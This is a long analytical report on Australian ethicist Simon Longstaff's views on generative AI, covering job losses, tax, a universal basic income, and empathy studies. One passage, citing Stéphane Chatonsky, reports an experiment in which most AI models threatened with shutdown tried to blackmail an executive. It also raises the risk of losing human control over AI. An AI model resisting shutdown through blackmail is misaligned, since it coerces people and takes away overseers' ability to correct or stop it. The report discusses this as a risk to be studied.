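# Simon Longstaff on generative AI in the Australian media, 2023 to 2026

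## Who Simon Longstaff is and what he had said about technology before ChatGPT

Simon Longstaff is an Australian philosopher and the executive director of The Ethics Centre, a not-for-profit organisation in Sydney that helps people and institutions reason about ethical decisions. He has led it since 1991. In recent years he has commented publicly on generative AI, its effects on work and human relationships, and who should answer for its mistakes. Many of his arguments rest on ideas he published four years before ChatGPT existed.

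Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images or other content using patterns learned from training data. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. A user types a question and gets an answer in ordinary prose. RI-Lab's *Should we be worried about ChatGPT?*, an explainer from the Australian National University, lists translation, essays and poems among the things it can do. The model behind it has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and it uses those patterns to compose a new reply piece by piece. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical or emerging AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

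Longstaff left school at 16 and in early 1976 took a job on Groote Eylandt, a remote island with a manganese mine in the Gulf of Carpentaria. He cleaned toilets and emptied bins, then trained as a paramedic and fire officer. The Lalara clan of the island's Anindilyakwa people adopted him, and he still visits. He told this story in May 2026 to Georgie Healy, host of Day One's podcast *In the Blink of AI*. (The published transcript swaps the two speakers' names.) He later studied law in Sydney, taught in Tasmania and spent five years at Magdalene College, Cambridge. His research there for a master's degree and a doctorate covered political philosophy, ethics and the philosophy of education, according to The Wheeler Centre's *Simon Longstaff*. He returned to Australia in mid-1991 and became The Ethics Centre's first executive director.

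The Anglican parish of St James' Church in Sydney set up the Centre in 1989 to work with the city's businesses. The Centre separated from the church in 1996 and is now secular. It runs free counselling for people facing an ethical dilemma, helped bring ethics classes into primary schools in New South Wales, and co-founded the Festival of Dangerous Ideas, a series of public talks. It takes no government funding. Its supporters have included the banks Westpac and ANZ and the mining company BHP.

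Much of Longstaff's work deals with particular cases. After Australian cricketers tampered with the ball in a 2018 Test match in Cape Town, he led the Centre's review of the culture behind the cheating. A major bank once made him the final arbiter of disputes with its staff. In *Can Australian cricket find one truth?*, Longstaff (2026) recalls an employee whom the bank accused of claiming credit for a transaction someone else had arranged. Eighteen months of enquiries had gone against the employee. Longstaff sent the bank's representatives to the nearest branch to print the record. The employee's evidence was on the second of its two pages, and the computer screen had only ever shown the first.

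### Ethics and morality

Longstaff uses the word "ethics" in a narrower sense than most people do. In the Day One interview, he starts from the old claim that the unexamined life is not worth living. He says human beings have instincts and desires like other animals, but can also stop, think and choose differently. Morality, in his sense, does not require this reflection. A person adopts values and principles from parents, a faith or the surrounding society and applies them from habit. Asked why they are truthful, such a person may only be able to answer "that's just what we do". An ethical life requires people to keep checking that their values are the right ones and that they are applying them properly.

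His everyday example is a shopper choosing between cheap eggs from caged hens and slightly more expensive free-range ones. If she stops to ask which to buy, she is doing ethics, whichever she chooses.

Many philosophers use the two words interchangeably, so the distinction is Longstaff's own stipulation, not settled usage. If every value is always open to question, it is hard to see what a person would use to question it. In a 2026 essay on complexity, Longstaff considers nearly the opposite complaint, that fixed values make people rigid in a changing world, and replies that reflection constantly refreshes core values without forever changing them. That seems right as a description of thoughtful people, but it does not explain how to recognise a value that needs replacing.

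The distinction applies to practical decisions about technology. A company that buys an AI system because its competitors have is acting from habit, in Longstaff's terms, even if the system turns out to do some good.

### The principles of 2018

Longstaff set out his view of technology at length in *Ethical by Design*, a September 2018 report for the Centre. He wrote it with Matthew Beard, a moral philosopher who had advised the Australian Army on the ethics of military technology. They meant their principles to cover every made thing, including wheelbarrows and weapons. The technology scandals of the time came from social media. Facebook had said it did not predict that outsiders would use its platform to manipulate people politically, and Longstaff and Beard thought an approach to design that could miss this was inadequate.

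They reject the idea that a technology is neutral until somebody uses it. A person holding a gun, they argue, sees the world as a set of possible targets and must choose whether to fire, a choice an unarmed person does not face. Borrowing from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, they also describe a habit of mind they call "techno-logic", which treats everything as a problem to measure, control and use. Their example is a 2014 study in which researchers adjusted Facebook users' news feeds to see whether happier or gloomier posts would change the users' moods. The researchers did not screen for people with fragile mental health or debrief anyone afterwards.

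Beard and Longstaff nonetheless argue that machines can't be blamed for the harm they cause, because moral responsibility requires the ability to have acted otherwise. A technology would need more than human-level intelligence, as well as conscience and mortality, they write, before anyone could hold it morally responsible. In 2018 this was a remote hypothetical. Longstaff later returned to mortality to explain what separates people from much more capable machines.

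The report has eight principles:

- **Ought before can:** ask whether a thing should exist before asking whether anyone can build it.
- **Non-instrumentalism:** never design technology in which people are merely parts of the machine.
- **Self-determination:** maximise the freedom of everyone the design affects.
- **Responsibility:** anticipate all possible uses and design for them.
- **Net benefit:** do more good than harm, and reduce the harm as far as possible even then.
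- **Fairness:** treat like cases alike, and justify any difference in treatment.
- **Accessibility:** design with the most vulnerable user in mind.
- **Purpose:** be honest about what the thing can do, and make it solve a genuine problem.

The principle "ought before can" governs the other seven. Philosophers have long accepted that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beard and Longstaff add that if something can exist, it does not follow that it should. They illustrate this with *Jurassic Park*, in which scientists bring dinosaurs back to life and a mathematician objects that they were too busy wondering whether they could to ask whether they should. The order of the questions matters in practice because the best protection against a harmful technology is its absence, which is lost once someone builds it.

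In 2015, the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued the other side, telling bioethicists to "get out of the way" of research because people die when it is delayed. Beard and Longstaff accept that delay has ethical drawbacks, but answer that people should work out how to balance innovation against restraint before they face a particular decision. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to strike that balance, such as how much suffering from delay would justify releasing a doubtful treatment.

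They have less patience with developers who say that somebody else will build the technology anyway. They point out that a man may be certain his loved ones will die one day, but that does not entitle him to kill them for pay. This is hard to fault as a point about excuses, but it is less convincing against a developer who is worried about consequences. A killing takes years from somebody's life, whereas a firm that declines to build an AI system may only delay it by a few months and leave the market to a more careless rival. Restraint then probably has to come from agreements or law. The two authors leave governments to decide which of the principles, if any, should be compulsory.

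Non-instrumentalism draws on Immanuel Kant, who distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and are irreplaceable. Technology is supposed to benefit people, so it should not be designed to use them as components. The case study is reCaptcha, a test websites use to tell human visitors from software. Visitors retyped words that were hard to read, or clicked on every picture with a lion in it. Most did not know that their answers were also training AI to read script and recognise images. Beard and Longstaff say this may have been exploitation. They suggest that Google, which had acquired reCaptcha in 2009, could have told people and let them opt out of the training while still passing the test.

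Under that remedy, people would still supply free labour to a machine, but they would know about it and have agreed to it. So the principle works better as a demand for consent and respect than as a ban on people forming part of a technical system. Read this way, it applies directly to generative AI, which developers have trained on vast amounts of writing and pictures that people made for other reasons, and reCaptcha has probably held up better than any other case in the report.

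The principle of responsibility starts with foresight. Users constantly do things with products that the designers never intended, but Beard and Longstaff think designers could predict much of this if they took the time. They hold designers responsible for the purpose they had in mind, the values they built in, and the product's affordances, meaning the uses its design makes possible. For example, a cash machine that requires a PIN shuts out most thieves, and tiny text around an "unsubscribe" link discourages people from leaving a mailing list. Users are responsible for what they choose to do with the product, including any use that nobody planned.

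Designers are not to blame for effects that were unforeseeable. If they can foresee a misuse but cannot prevent it, as with hammers, they may still go ahead, provided the benefits outweigh the harm, they do not intend the harm, and they have taken all reasonable steps against it.

"Killer robots", weapons that could attack without a human operator, are the hard case here. They might spare soldiers' lives, and civilians' too if they made better decisions than frightened people do. They might also open an "accountability gap", where a machine kills wrongly and it is unclear who should answer for it. Beard and Longstaff list two possible solutions. One is to keep a human in charge of the final decision to kill, and the other is to apply the principle of ought before can and never build the weapons. A human arbiter can be held to account, but may not have had enough time and information to judge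 what the machine recommended. Longstaff would face the same difficulty in May 2026, when he turned to who answers for AI.

The report also asks designers for evidence that a product meets the principles. An independent third party would check the evidence, and the product could then go to market with a mark of approval. One failing feature is enough to make the whole product ethically unsatisfactory, a standard that many ordinary devices would fail if it were taken literally. Beard and Longstaff do not rank the seven subordinate principles for cases where they conflict, such as when more freedom for users means less fairness to others. They also deliberately leave out technical rules, because they fear that rules would produce a culture of compliance in place of real responsibility. As a result, the independent checker must decide, product by product, how much evidence is enough.

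### The version for AI, and Longstaff's own commentary

The Centre published a version of the principles for AI on 11 May 2026. The Ethics Centre's *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026), a media release, credits Aubrey Blanche, the Centre's director of ethical advisory and strategic partnerships, who had spent more than 13 years in multinational technology companies. The new material builds on the framework that Longstaff and Beard wrote, but Longstaff did not write it, and quoting it as his view would be a mistake. The Centre plans to base its advisory work for organisations adopting AI on the new report, so it has an interest in the report's success.

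There are again eight principles, and "ought before can" is still the central one. The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can’t answer for us* (2026) describes what is new in their application. Blanche considers the environmental impact of training and running AI models at scale, and the hidden labour of content moderators and of the data annotators who label the examples from which models learn. She also discusses synthetic content, such as deepfakes, at a time when people already struggle to know which information to trust. The point about labour resembles the reCaptcha case, except that annotators and moderators know they are working, so telling them the truth and asking for their consent cannot be the whole remedy.

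The Ethics Centre also concedes that systems whose designers neither intend nor can fully explain some of their outputs do not fit neatly into frameworks written for technology that was easier to understand. Yet it maintains that the ethical foundations have not changed. These positions are hard to reconcile, because under the 2018 principle of responsibility, designers should anticipate all possible uses, and those who cannot fully explain what their system produces will struggle to do that. If the duty is unchanged, it may be an argument against releasing some of these systems at all.

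The readable record of Longstaff's own commentary on generative AI begins in February 2024. Its main texts are:

- **February 2024:** an essay on jobs, tax and a society with less employment.
- **2 September 2025:** Longstaff's *AI and rediscovering our humanity* (2025), an essay on what machines cannot do.
- **Late May 2026:** the hour-long Day One interview, on how society should govern AI and who answers for it.

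## February 2024: jobs, tax and a society with less employment

The Ethics Centre published Longstaff's *AI might pose a risk to humanity* on 27 February 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT's launch. He opens by saying that the biggest technology companies are single-minded in their pursuit of AGI, although nobody knows what it would look like or what risks it would bring. He says the debate about whether AI could destroy humanity should move at least as fast as the technology. He doesn't explain how AI could do this or estimate how likely it is, and soon turns to employment.

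Longstaff complains that people discuss what might destroy them and neglect the kind of society they might have to build. He writes that this second subject "cannot be found anywhere", in politics or in the media. As a claim about jobs, that was an exaggeration even then. His own example, the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike, was world news, and the actors feared that studios would replace them with digital copies. The Centre for Policy Futures' *If AI causes widespread job losses* (2025) records that by August 2025 an ABC Radio National programme was discussing whether a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without a work requirement or means test, could address job losses from AI.

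The complaint is fairer if he is talking about the purpose of such a society, which a debate about payments does not settle. When Day One asked him in May 2026 what kept him up at night, he said it was the lack of discussion about what kind of society people want once they have harnessed AI to its greatest potential.

Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, thinks instead that the neglected risk is the loss of human control over highly capable AI. The Centre also published his article, *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026), on 26 June 2026. He compares this risk with climate change, which has a United Nations scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and compulsory disclosures by Australian listed companies. Loss of control has a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments and a small community of researchers, and he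 concludes that we are "barely" taking it seriously.

Chatonsky considers job displacement a real and serious problem, but not the main danger. An AI system can be catastrophic without being hostile, he argues, if it values something more than human wellbeing, much as people who build a house over an ant nest bear the ants no malice. He cites a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic placed sixteen models in a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown. Most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible. He proposes an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel and reporting perhaps every six months.

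Longstaff and Chatonsky could both be right, because Longstaff is thinking of public conversation and Chatonsky of treaties, money and compulsory tests. People can talk a great deal about extinction and still do little to prevent it. But Longstaff can't really set that risk aside while he discusses employment. He hopes that machines will do much of a country's productive work while people share the proceeds, which is only attractive if people stay in control of the machines.

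### Cheaper machines and lost jobs

Longstaff argues that once a worker costs a firm more than a machine, the cheaper option "will always win in a competitive environment". A firm that kept its staff anyway would have higher costs than its rivals and lose customers to them. He therefore expects far more disruption than the optimists, who believe new technology always ends up creating more jobs than it destroys.

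This is sound if a machine can do the whole of somebody's job equally well. But most jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI may take over only some of them. Jobs and Skills Australia, the federal agency that advises on the workforce, concluded in *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) that generative AI is more likely to augment jobs, meaning that it helps people do them, than to replace them. In The Canberra Times' *AI helping shape a better future* (2025), Andrew Leigh, an economist and federal assistant minister, gave the agency's estimate that nearly nine in ten jobs are more exposed to augmentation than to full automation.

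That estimate is less comforting than it sounds, because it dates from August 2025 and AI systems have become much more capable since. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If AI lets one paralegal do the work of two, a law firm needs half as many paralegals for the same amount of work, though it may need just as many as before if lower fees bring in enough new clients. The underlying disagreement between Longstaff and the optimists is about which outcome will be more common, and he offers no argument about this in his essay.

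The layoffs of 2026 give him some support. *Job cuts mount across corporate Australia in 2026* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the software company WiseTech Global is cutting nearly 2,000 jobs, about 29 per cent of its worldwide workforce, as it builds AI into its products and operations. National Australia Bank plans to cut up to 2,500 jobs, but said it was doing so to simplify its operations and lower costs. Westpac said AI had nothing to do with changes affecting about 140 roles.

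Qantas announced in November that it would cut 850 jobs and outsource some corporate functions to the consulting firm Accenture. It presented the changes as an AI-driven overhaul, but unions accused it of using AI as an excuse. In *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, Jose and Chen (2026) quote Uri Gal of the University of Sydney Business School, who asks why Qantas needs to transfer the work to other employees, mainly in India, if AI is making it redundant. Longstaff compares an Australian worker with a machine, but firms can also hire cheaper workers abroad, as several did in 2026.

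Some employers have reversed job cuts they made because of AI. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that they found human judgement still mattered in many roles. This suggests that firms can take a while to find out which option is cheaper, but it doesn't refute the claim that the cheaper option wins.

Across the whole economy the effect was still small in late 2026. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026) reports that, in response to a new survey question, about 82 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their number of vacancies, 4 per cent said it had reduced them, and fewer than 1 per cent said it had increased them. About 8 per cent expected AI to reduce their vacancies over the next twelve months, according to Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries*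 (2026). These figures count every business equally, whatever its size, so they don't measure the share of jobs affected.

*The AI and employment in Australia report* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2026) also found no broad upheaval. Employment had grown more slowly in occupations that generative AI could automate, but the department called this result suggestive, not definitive. The report's data ran only to February 2026, and the labour market has weakened since. Unemployment rose from 4.4 per cent in May to 4.9 per cent in October, the highest rate for five years (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%*, 2026).

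The Bureau's trend figures show that between February 2024, the month of Longstaff's essay, and October 2026, the number of people with jobs rose by about 4 per cent and the number of unemployed people by about 27 per cent. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the recent rise in unemployment, since the Reserve Bank, Australia's central bank, had raised interest rates five times in 2026 to fight inflation. In November the Bank forecast that unemployment would reach only 5.0 per cent by mid-2028, as Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026) notes, but October's rate was already above the 4.7 per cent the Bank had forecast for December.

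AI has not yet displaced millions of workers in Australia, as pessimists fear it will. Longstaff's prediction of such displacement is hard to fault but also hard to use because he gave no date for it.

### Middle-class anger and the tax base

Longstaff writes that earlier technologies mostly displaced labourers and artisans, but that this time the middle class will bear at least as much of the burden. The evidence on exposure supports him. Charts in Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) show professional and clerical jobs as more exposed than other work, though more to augmentation than to automation. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, Wiltshire and Chang of the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, name radiologists, lawyers, middle managers and financial analysts among those at risk.

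Job vacancies are a less reliable guide. In the three months to August 2026, they fell 17.3 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services but rose 14.1 per cent in finance and insurance, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Job vacancies fall again in August 2026* (2026).

Leigh sees an opportunity for the same people. Populations are ageing and many employers cannot find enough staff, so he expects AI to help nurses, technicians and caseworkers do more skilled work for better pay. He adds that computers had already eroded middle-skill jobs, which makes the coming change less new than Longstaff suggests. But Leigh's hopes depend on strong unions, training and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI.

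Young people may feel the change first, because an employer can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone or announcing a cut. In the Reserve Bank note *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, Major (2026) therefore tracks young workers and graduates as well as occupations exposed to AI. MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) reports that the Bank's assistant governor, Sarah Hunter, saw little evidence of large effects on total employment in advanced economies, but emerging signs of weaker hiring among younger workers in exposed occupations.

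Longstaff writes that few situations are more explosive than an angry and resentful middle class, and that the transition could cause this anger even if the optimists are right about the number of jobs. In the Day One interview he goes further and says that a disgruntled middle class has led every revolution in history, with the working class as its foot soldiers, naming the French, American and Russian revolutions.

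"Every" is wrong, because the Haitian Revolution began in 1791 as an uprising of enslaved people, and the leaders of the American Revolution included some of the richest landowners in Virginia. The examples also leave out the many recessions in which middle-class people lost their jobs but did not revolt. His more modest point about the transition has better support. Wiltshire and Chang note that early in the Industrial Revolution, real wages stagnated for decades and working conditions worsened before living standards rose. So far, the Australian response to AI layoffs has been union complaints and a senator's criticism, which are part of ordinary democratic politics.

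Lastly, Longstaff asks how Australia will pay for essential services if machines replace workers. The country relies heavily on taxing labour, and personal income tax supplies about half of federal revenue. He lists a tax on automated systems, higher company taxes and a broader consumption tax as options, but wonders whether any government could introduce them while so many voters felt vulnerable.

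Well-paid workers pay a disproportionate share of income tax, so job losses among professionals would cost the government more than the same number among the low-paid. Some of the lost wages would become company profits, which the government can also tax, but some would leave the country. An accounting firm that replaces staff with an American AI system, for example, sends part of its old wage bill overseas. More Australians have jobs now than when Longstaff wrote, so for now the tax base is not shrinking in the way he fears.

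Wiltshire and Chang want governments to plan now for scenarios they call unlikely but not inconceivable, including the collapse of the tax base. Their options include unemployment insurance, early access to retirement savings, retraining accounts and a shorter working week. Apart from the shorter week, these mostly help people until they find another job, while Longstaff is asking what happens if there are not enough jobs.

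### Athens and Indigenous Australia

Longstaff distinguishes a job, which is paid employment, from work, which is any purposeful activity. A society with fewer jobs would still have plenty of work, such as caring for people and making things by hand, though much of it might be unpaid. He gives two historical precedents for a good life with less paid employment.

One is ancient Athens, where enslaved people did much of the heavy labour and citizens, he says, found deep satisfaction in civic life, sitting in the courts and making the laws. Longstaff calls slavery "pernicious" and proposes that machines do the work instead. This answers the moral objection, provided the machines cannot themselves be wronged. He also concedes in the interview that a city-state was much smaller and simpler than a modern country.

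The historical objection is harder to meet, because many Athenian citizens worked for a living as farmers, craftsmen, traders and rowers. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates describes the Assembly, where citizens voted on laws and war, as a crowd of cobblers, carpenters, smiths and farmers. Building accounts for the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, show citizens, resident foreigners and slaves working on the same site, many of them for a drachma a day. The city began paying jurors in the fifth century BC, and later paid people to attend the Assembly, because poorer men could not easily give up a day's earnings. Women, who did much of the household work, had no vote.

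Athens is therefore weak evidence that people flourish when they don't need to earn. It is better evidence that working people will take on demanding public duties if they are paid for their time. Athens paid only those who turned up, whereas a UBI has no such condition, so Longstaff would need another reason to expect people to spend their free time on civic life.

His other precedent is Indigenous Australia before colonisation. Nobody had an employer or a wage, he says, and people divided their time between getting food, family, art and spiritual life. This is the stronger example because it does not depend on one group living off another's labour, and it shows that a rich life is possible without employment. But people in these societies still had to hunt, gather and look after one another, and their families depended on them. In a highly automated economy, a person who lost their job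 could also lose the feeling of being needed. Indigenous people also had access to the land that fed them, while someone without a wage in modern Sydney has no equivalent.

### The universal commons and the cost of a basic income

In February 2024 Longstaff only asked whether Australia might introduce a universal basic income, funded by a large share of the gains from automation. In May 2026 he told Healy that a basic income has to be "rationally grounded", and he justified it with the universal commons, an idea he had worked on for some years with the businessman and philanthropist Alan Schwartz.

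Longstaff uses the example of a potato farm. The grower buys or rents land, pays wages and other costs, sells the potatoes and keeps the profit. But the farm also depends on clean water, clean air and a peaceful society, and the grower pays less for these than they are worth. Longstaff thinks that some of the profit should go towards maintaining them, and that a further share should go to everybody, as their common owners. The payment would be more like a dividend to shareholders than a benefit for the unemployed, and people with jobs would receive it too.

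With that income, he suggests, some people would commute to paid jobs while others cared for neighbours or swapped eggs from their back garden for a good cook's meals. Such swaps raise little tax, so the scheme would depend even more on the profits of automated industry. Longstaff expects those profits to be large. By his own uncertain estimate, Australia keeps 1 to 4 per cent of the value of its lithium, partly because processing it is dirty and dangerous. More of the value could stay if machines did that work in Australia, but that depends on who owns the machines, and other countries can automate their refineries too.

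Schwartz (2018), in *A better measure of value*, credits the idea to Longstaff and describes a far more ambitious plan, the Universal Commons, which would claim all the earth's natural and social capital, from clean water to literacy, on behalf of every living person. Each person would hold one equal share that they could not sell. Companies would lease what they used and return it undamaged, and part of the fees would go to everyone as a universal income. Schwartz admits that the plan seems far-fetched and calls measurement its weakest link, since somebody would have to reliably measure things like public health and social trust. Coggan (2018), in *Challenges Within ‘Global Overhaul’ of the Economy*, reported that experts had mixed reactions to the project.

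Schwartz would charge companies for what they use, whereas Longstaff speaks of a share of their profits. The difference matters for AI because a software company that replaces thousands of clerks might make large profits while using little land or water, so a usage fee could miss much of the gain from automation. Schwartz would also pay everyone on earth, while Longstaff presents the payment as part of a prosperous Australia. If the commons belongs to all humanity, it is hard to see why Australians should keep the whole dividend from Australian lithium.

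Parts of the idea are much older. In his 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*, Thomas Paine argued that landowners owed everyone compensation for the loss of a common inheritance. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. *Common Wealth Dividends* places both in a tradition of universal payments financed by fees on the private use of common resources. Herodotus wrote that the ancient Athenians were about to share out a windfall from their silver mines, at ten drachmas a man, when the politician Themistocles persuaded them to spend it on warships.

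Alaska's dividend has usually been between US$1,000 and US$2,000 a year, which is too little to live on. By this report's own rough calculation, a payment in Australia would have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Australian Employment Falls 43,500 While Trend Employment Adds 7,200* (2026) gives the official number of employed people in October 2026 as 14,738,600. They made up 63.3 per cent of the population aged 15 and over, which was therefore about 23.3 million. Paying everyone in that age group A$5,000 a year, or about A$96 a week, would cost roughly A$116 billion. That is more than four-fifths of the roughly A$140 billion a year that company tax raised in the mid-2020s.

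The government already spends that money on other things. It could recover part of the cost by taxing the payment or reducing other benefits. But A$5,000 is only about a quarter of JobSeeker, the unemployment benefit that Wiltshire and Chang call "punitively low". Paying everyone A$20,000 would cost about A$466 billion, more than three times company tax revenue.

Longstaff is imagining a much richer, automated economy, and we cannot tell from today's tax receipts what that economy could afford. But at current tax rates, taxable company profits would have to grow by more than 80% just to fund the A$5,000 payment without cutting other spending, and the government would still have to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer paid.

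## September 2025: what he says machines cannot do

A basic income would not settle what people should do with their time, a question Longstaff takes up in *AI and rediscovering our humanity*. He begins with old hopes of a life without toil, from the Garden of Eden to Francis Bacon, whose *Novum Organum* of 1620 helped lay the foundations of modern science. Since the Industrial Revolution, he says, people have mostly had to fit the demands of industry, often as little more than cogs. Unions and labour laws improved conditions, but too much work still involves "dirt, danger and mind-numbing drudgery". He would gladly hand such work to machines, which cannot suffer as people do.

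As he did in 2024, Longstaff expects AI to displace well-paid office workers too. He thinks a society can plan for this, but only if people work out what no machine can do, however sophisticated. He doesn't claim to have a full answer, and he bases most of his case on one example, a doctor telling a patient about an illness.

### Work without a job

Longstaff argues that people need jobs mainly for the income, and that they have always done meaningful work without having a job. For centuries parents, usually mothers, have raised children unpaid. Elders and artists have kept their communities' cultures alive without being employed to do it.

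Child-rearing shows that unpaid work can matter enormously, but many of the women who did it depended on a husband's income and had little money of their own if they wanted to leave. Longstaff ends the essay by asking how society will fund the work that only humans can do once machines do most of the jobs. The universal payment he later defended would at least go directly to the carer.

He is less convincing when he plays down the other things a job provides. In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had plenty of free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose and a social position. The villagers were also very poor, so we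 cannot tell how they would have lived on a secure income.

### The doctor's hand and the conveyor belt

In his main example, Longstaff writes that AI can already detect some cancers faster and more effectively than any doctor, and that a machine might convincingly simulate sympathy. But he argues that a doctor's touch has a special meaning for the patient because the doctor knows what it is to be mortal. In the Day One interview, he imagines an automated pathology system reporting that Healy has only months to live. He says only another human being could put a hand on her shoulder and break the news with both of them knowing what it means to face death.

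Longstaff's second reason in the essay for preferring a person is that even a routine act of care can be special because another human has chosen to do it. In 2026 he illustrated this with a safety system that detects a worker's hand approaching a dangerous conveyor belt and stops the belt. The system protects the hand, but a colleague who shouted "stop" would also have shown that she cared about the worker. Longstaff predicts that a firm that left this to machines would gradually lose the habit of care.

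The colleague at the belt can care without thinking about death, and a doctor who knows she will die may still deliver a diagnosis coldly. Patients probably value the care most, and shared mortality helps to explain why a person can give it.

Longstaff offers no evidence for his prediction about workplaces. Factories have fitted guards and automatic cut-offs to machinery for generations, and it isn't obvious that this has made their workers care less about one another. A worker might also sensibly prefer a system that monitors constantly to a kind colleague whose attention sometimes lapses. Longstaff would probably agree, since he wants AI used as widely as possible to support people. A firm that followed his advice would install the system and still expect its staff to look out for each other.

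### Sine waves and samples

To support the point about mortality, Longstaff writes that machines inhabit a digital world while humans are "wholly analogue", and that a digital approximation of something analogue is never complete. In the interview he gives the example of a sine wave, the smooth, regular curve of a pure musical tone. A computer turns the curve into bits, which he says gives the copy jagged edges that become finer but never disappear.

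This is misleading. A computer measures the height of the wave at regular moments and stores those measurements, called samples. It stores nothing about the curve in between, but the samples can be enough to determine it. The sampling theorem, which the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1949, applies to any band-limited signal, meaning one that contains no frequency above some limit *B*. If a computer takes more than 2*B* samples a second, only one such signal fits them, and this formula recovers it exactly:

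f(t) = Σ f(n/r) · sinc(rt − n)

Here *r* is the number of samples per second, *n* runs through all the whole numbers, and sinc(x) means sin(πx)/(πx), with a value of 1 at x = 0. Each sample contributes a smooth ripple that has the sample's height at the time of that sample and is zero at the times of all the others. The ripples add up to the original curve.

Compact discs rely on this. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, and a disc holds 44,100 samples for each second of music. A small error remains because the recorder rounds each measurement to one of 65,536 values. If the signal swings between −1 and +1 volt, those values are about 30 millionths of a volt apart, so rounding shifts a sample by at most 15 millionths of a volt. Studio equipment that uses 16.8 million values cuts this to 0.06 millionths. The analogue original isn't perfectly smooth either, because the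 random motion of electrons in a 1,000-ohm resistor at room temperature produces noise about ten times as large as that smaller error over the range of human hearing.

Strictly speaking, Longstaff is right that a digital copy is incomplete, because rounding error never vanishes and the theorem assumes an endless series of samples, which no recording has. But the missing part can be smaller than the noise in the original, and he has not shown that it contains anything important to human life. His own example suggests it does not, because pathology systems work from digitised images and he says they spot early cancer more accurately than any human eye. "Wholly analogue" is also too strong for creatures whose genes use a four-letter code and whose nerve cells signal largely in all-or-nothing pulses.

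Longstaff's point about mortality doesn't depend on AI being digital. If engineers built an AI system from analogue circuits, he would presumably still want a person to tell him that he was dying. He would do better to say that a doctor, like the patient, has one life and can lose it, whereas the operators of an AI system can copy, back up and restart it.

### How people rate empathy from machines

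Researchers disagree about whether a carer's inner life matters to the person receiving care. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) sets out the view that patients must sense real feeling in a carer to get the medical benefits of empathy. Others think the source of the comfort matters little if the patient feels comforted. Experiments can at least show what people prefer, and whether they respond to the words or to their belief about who wrote them.

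*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for Longstaff. It reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* adds that the label made almost no difference when replies concentrated on understanding, but did matter when they expressed shared feeling or concern. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get one from AI immediately. Some waited just so that a person would read what they had written, even if that person would not reply.

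Outside such experiments the words differ too, and AI's are often better. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. They showed each of 1,454 people in the United States a single reply, with a true or false label naming its author as a doctor or a chatbot. The average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

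| Who wrote the reply | Labelled as a doctor's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The doctor's label added about 0.3 points and ChatGPT's wording about 1 point, so ChatGPT's replies scored well above doctors' own even when labelled as AI. The comparison favours ChatGPT because the doctors were answering strangers on a forum. Trained readers who did not know who wrote each reply judged the doctors' replies much more rushed.

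Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested a case closer to that of Longstaff's cancer patient. In late 2023 they showed imaginary messages to 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system, including an exchange about a possible cancer on a scan. On a five-point scale of how cared for they felt, the panel rated AI's drafts 0.43 points higher than the doctors'. Naming AI rather than a human as the author reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points. The researchers found no sign that this reduction was larger for the possible cancer than for a routine prescription refill, although reading about an imaginary scan is very different from receiving one's own result.

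Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human and an AI source, both truthfully labelled. In four studies, participants chose the human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The pattern was the same in the last study, where 148 people asked for replies about events in their own lives. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people value human empathy because it demands something of the giver. The human writers were strangers, so the studies did not test how AI compares with a friend or a family doctor.

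*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) is the closest test of Longstaff's idea of shared experience. The researchers asked 500 people to rate relationship advice, some written by people and some by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The AI advice scored higher for quality, recognition of feelings and desire to help. It scored no higher on whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences, and an AI label lowered the average rating on that question from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5. An earlier experiment with 641 people found no significant effect of the label, but nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions. The team therefore made the label more prominent the second time.

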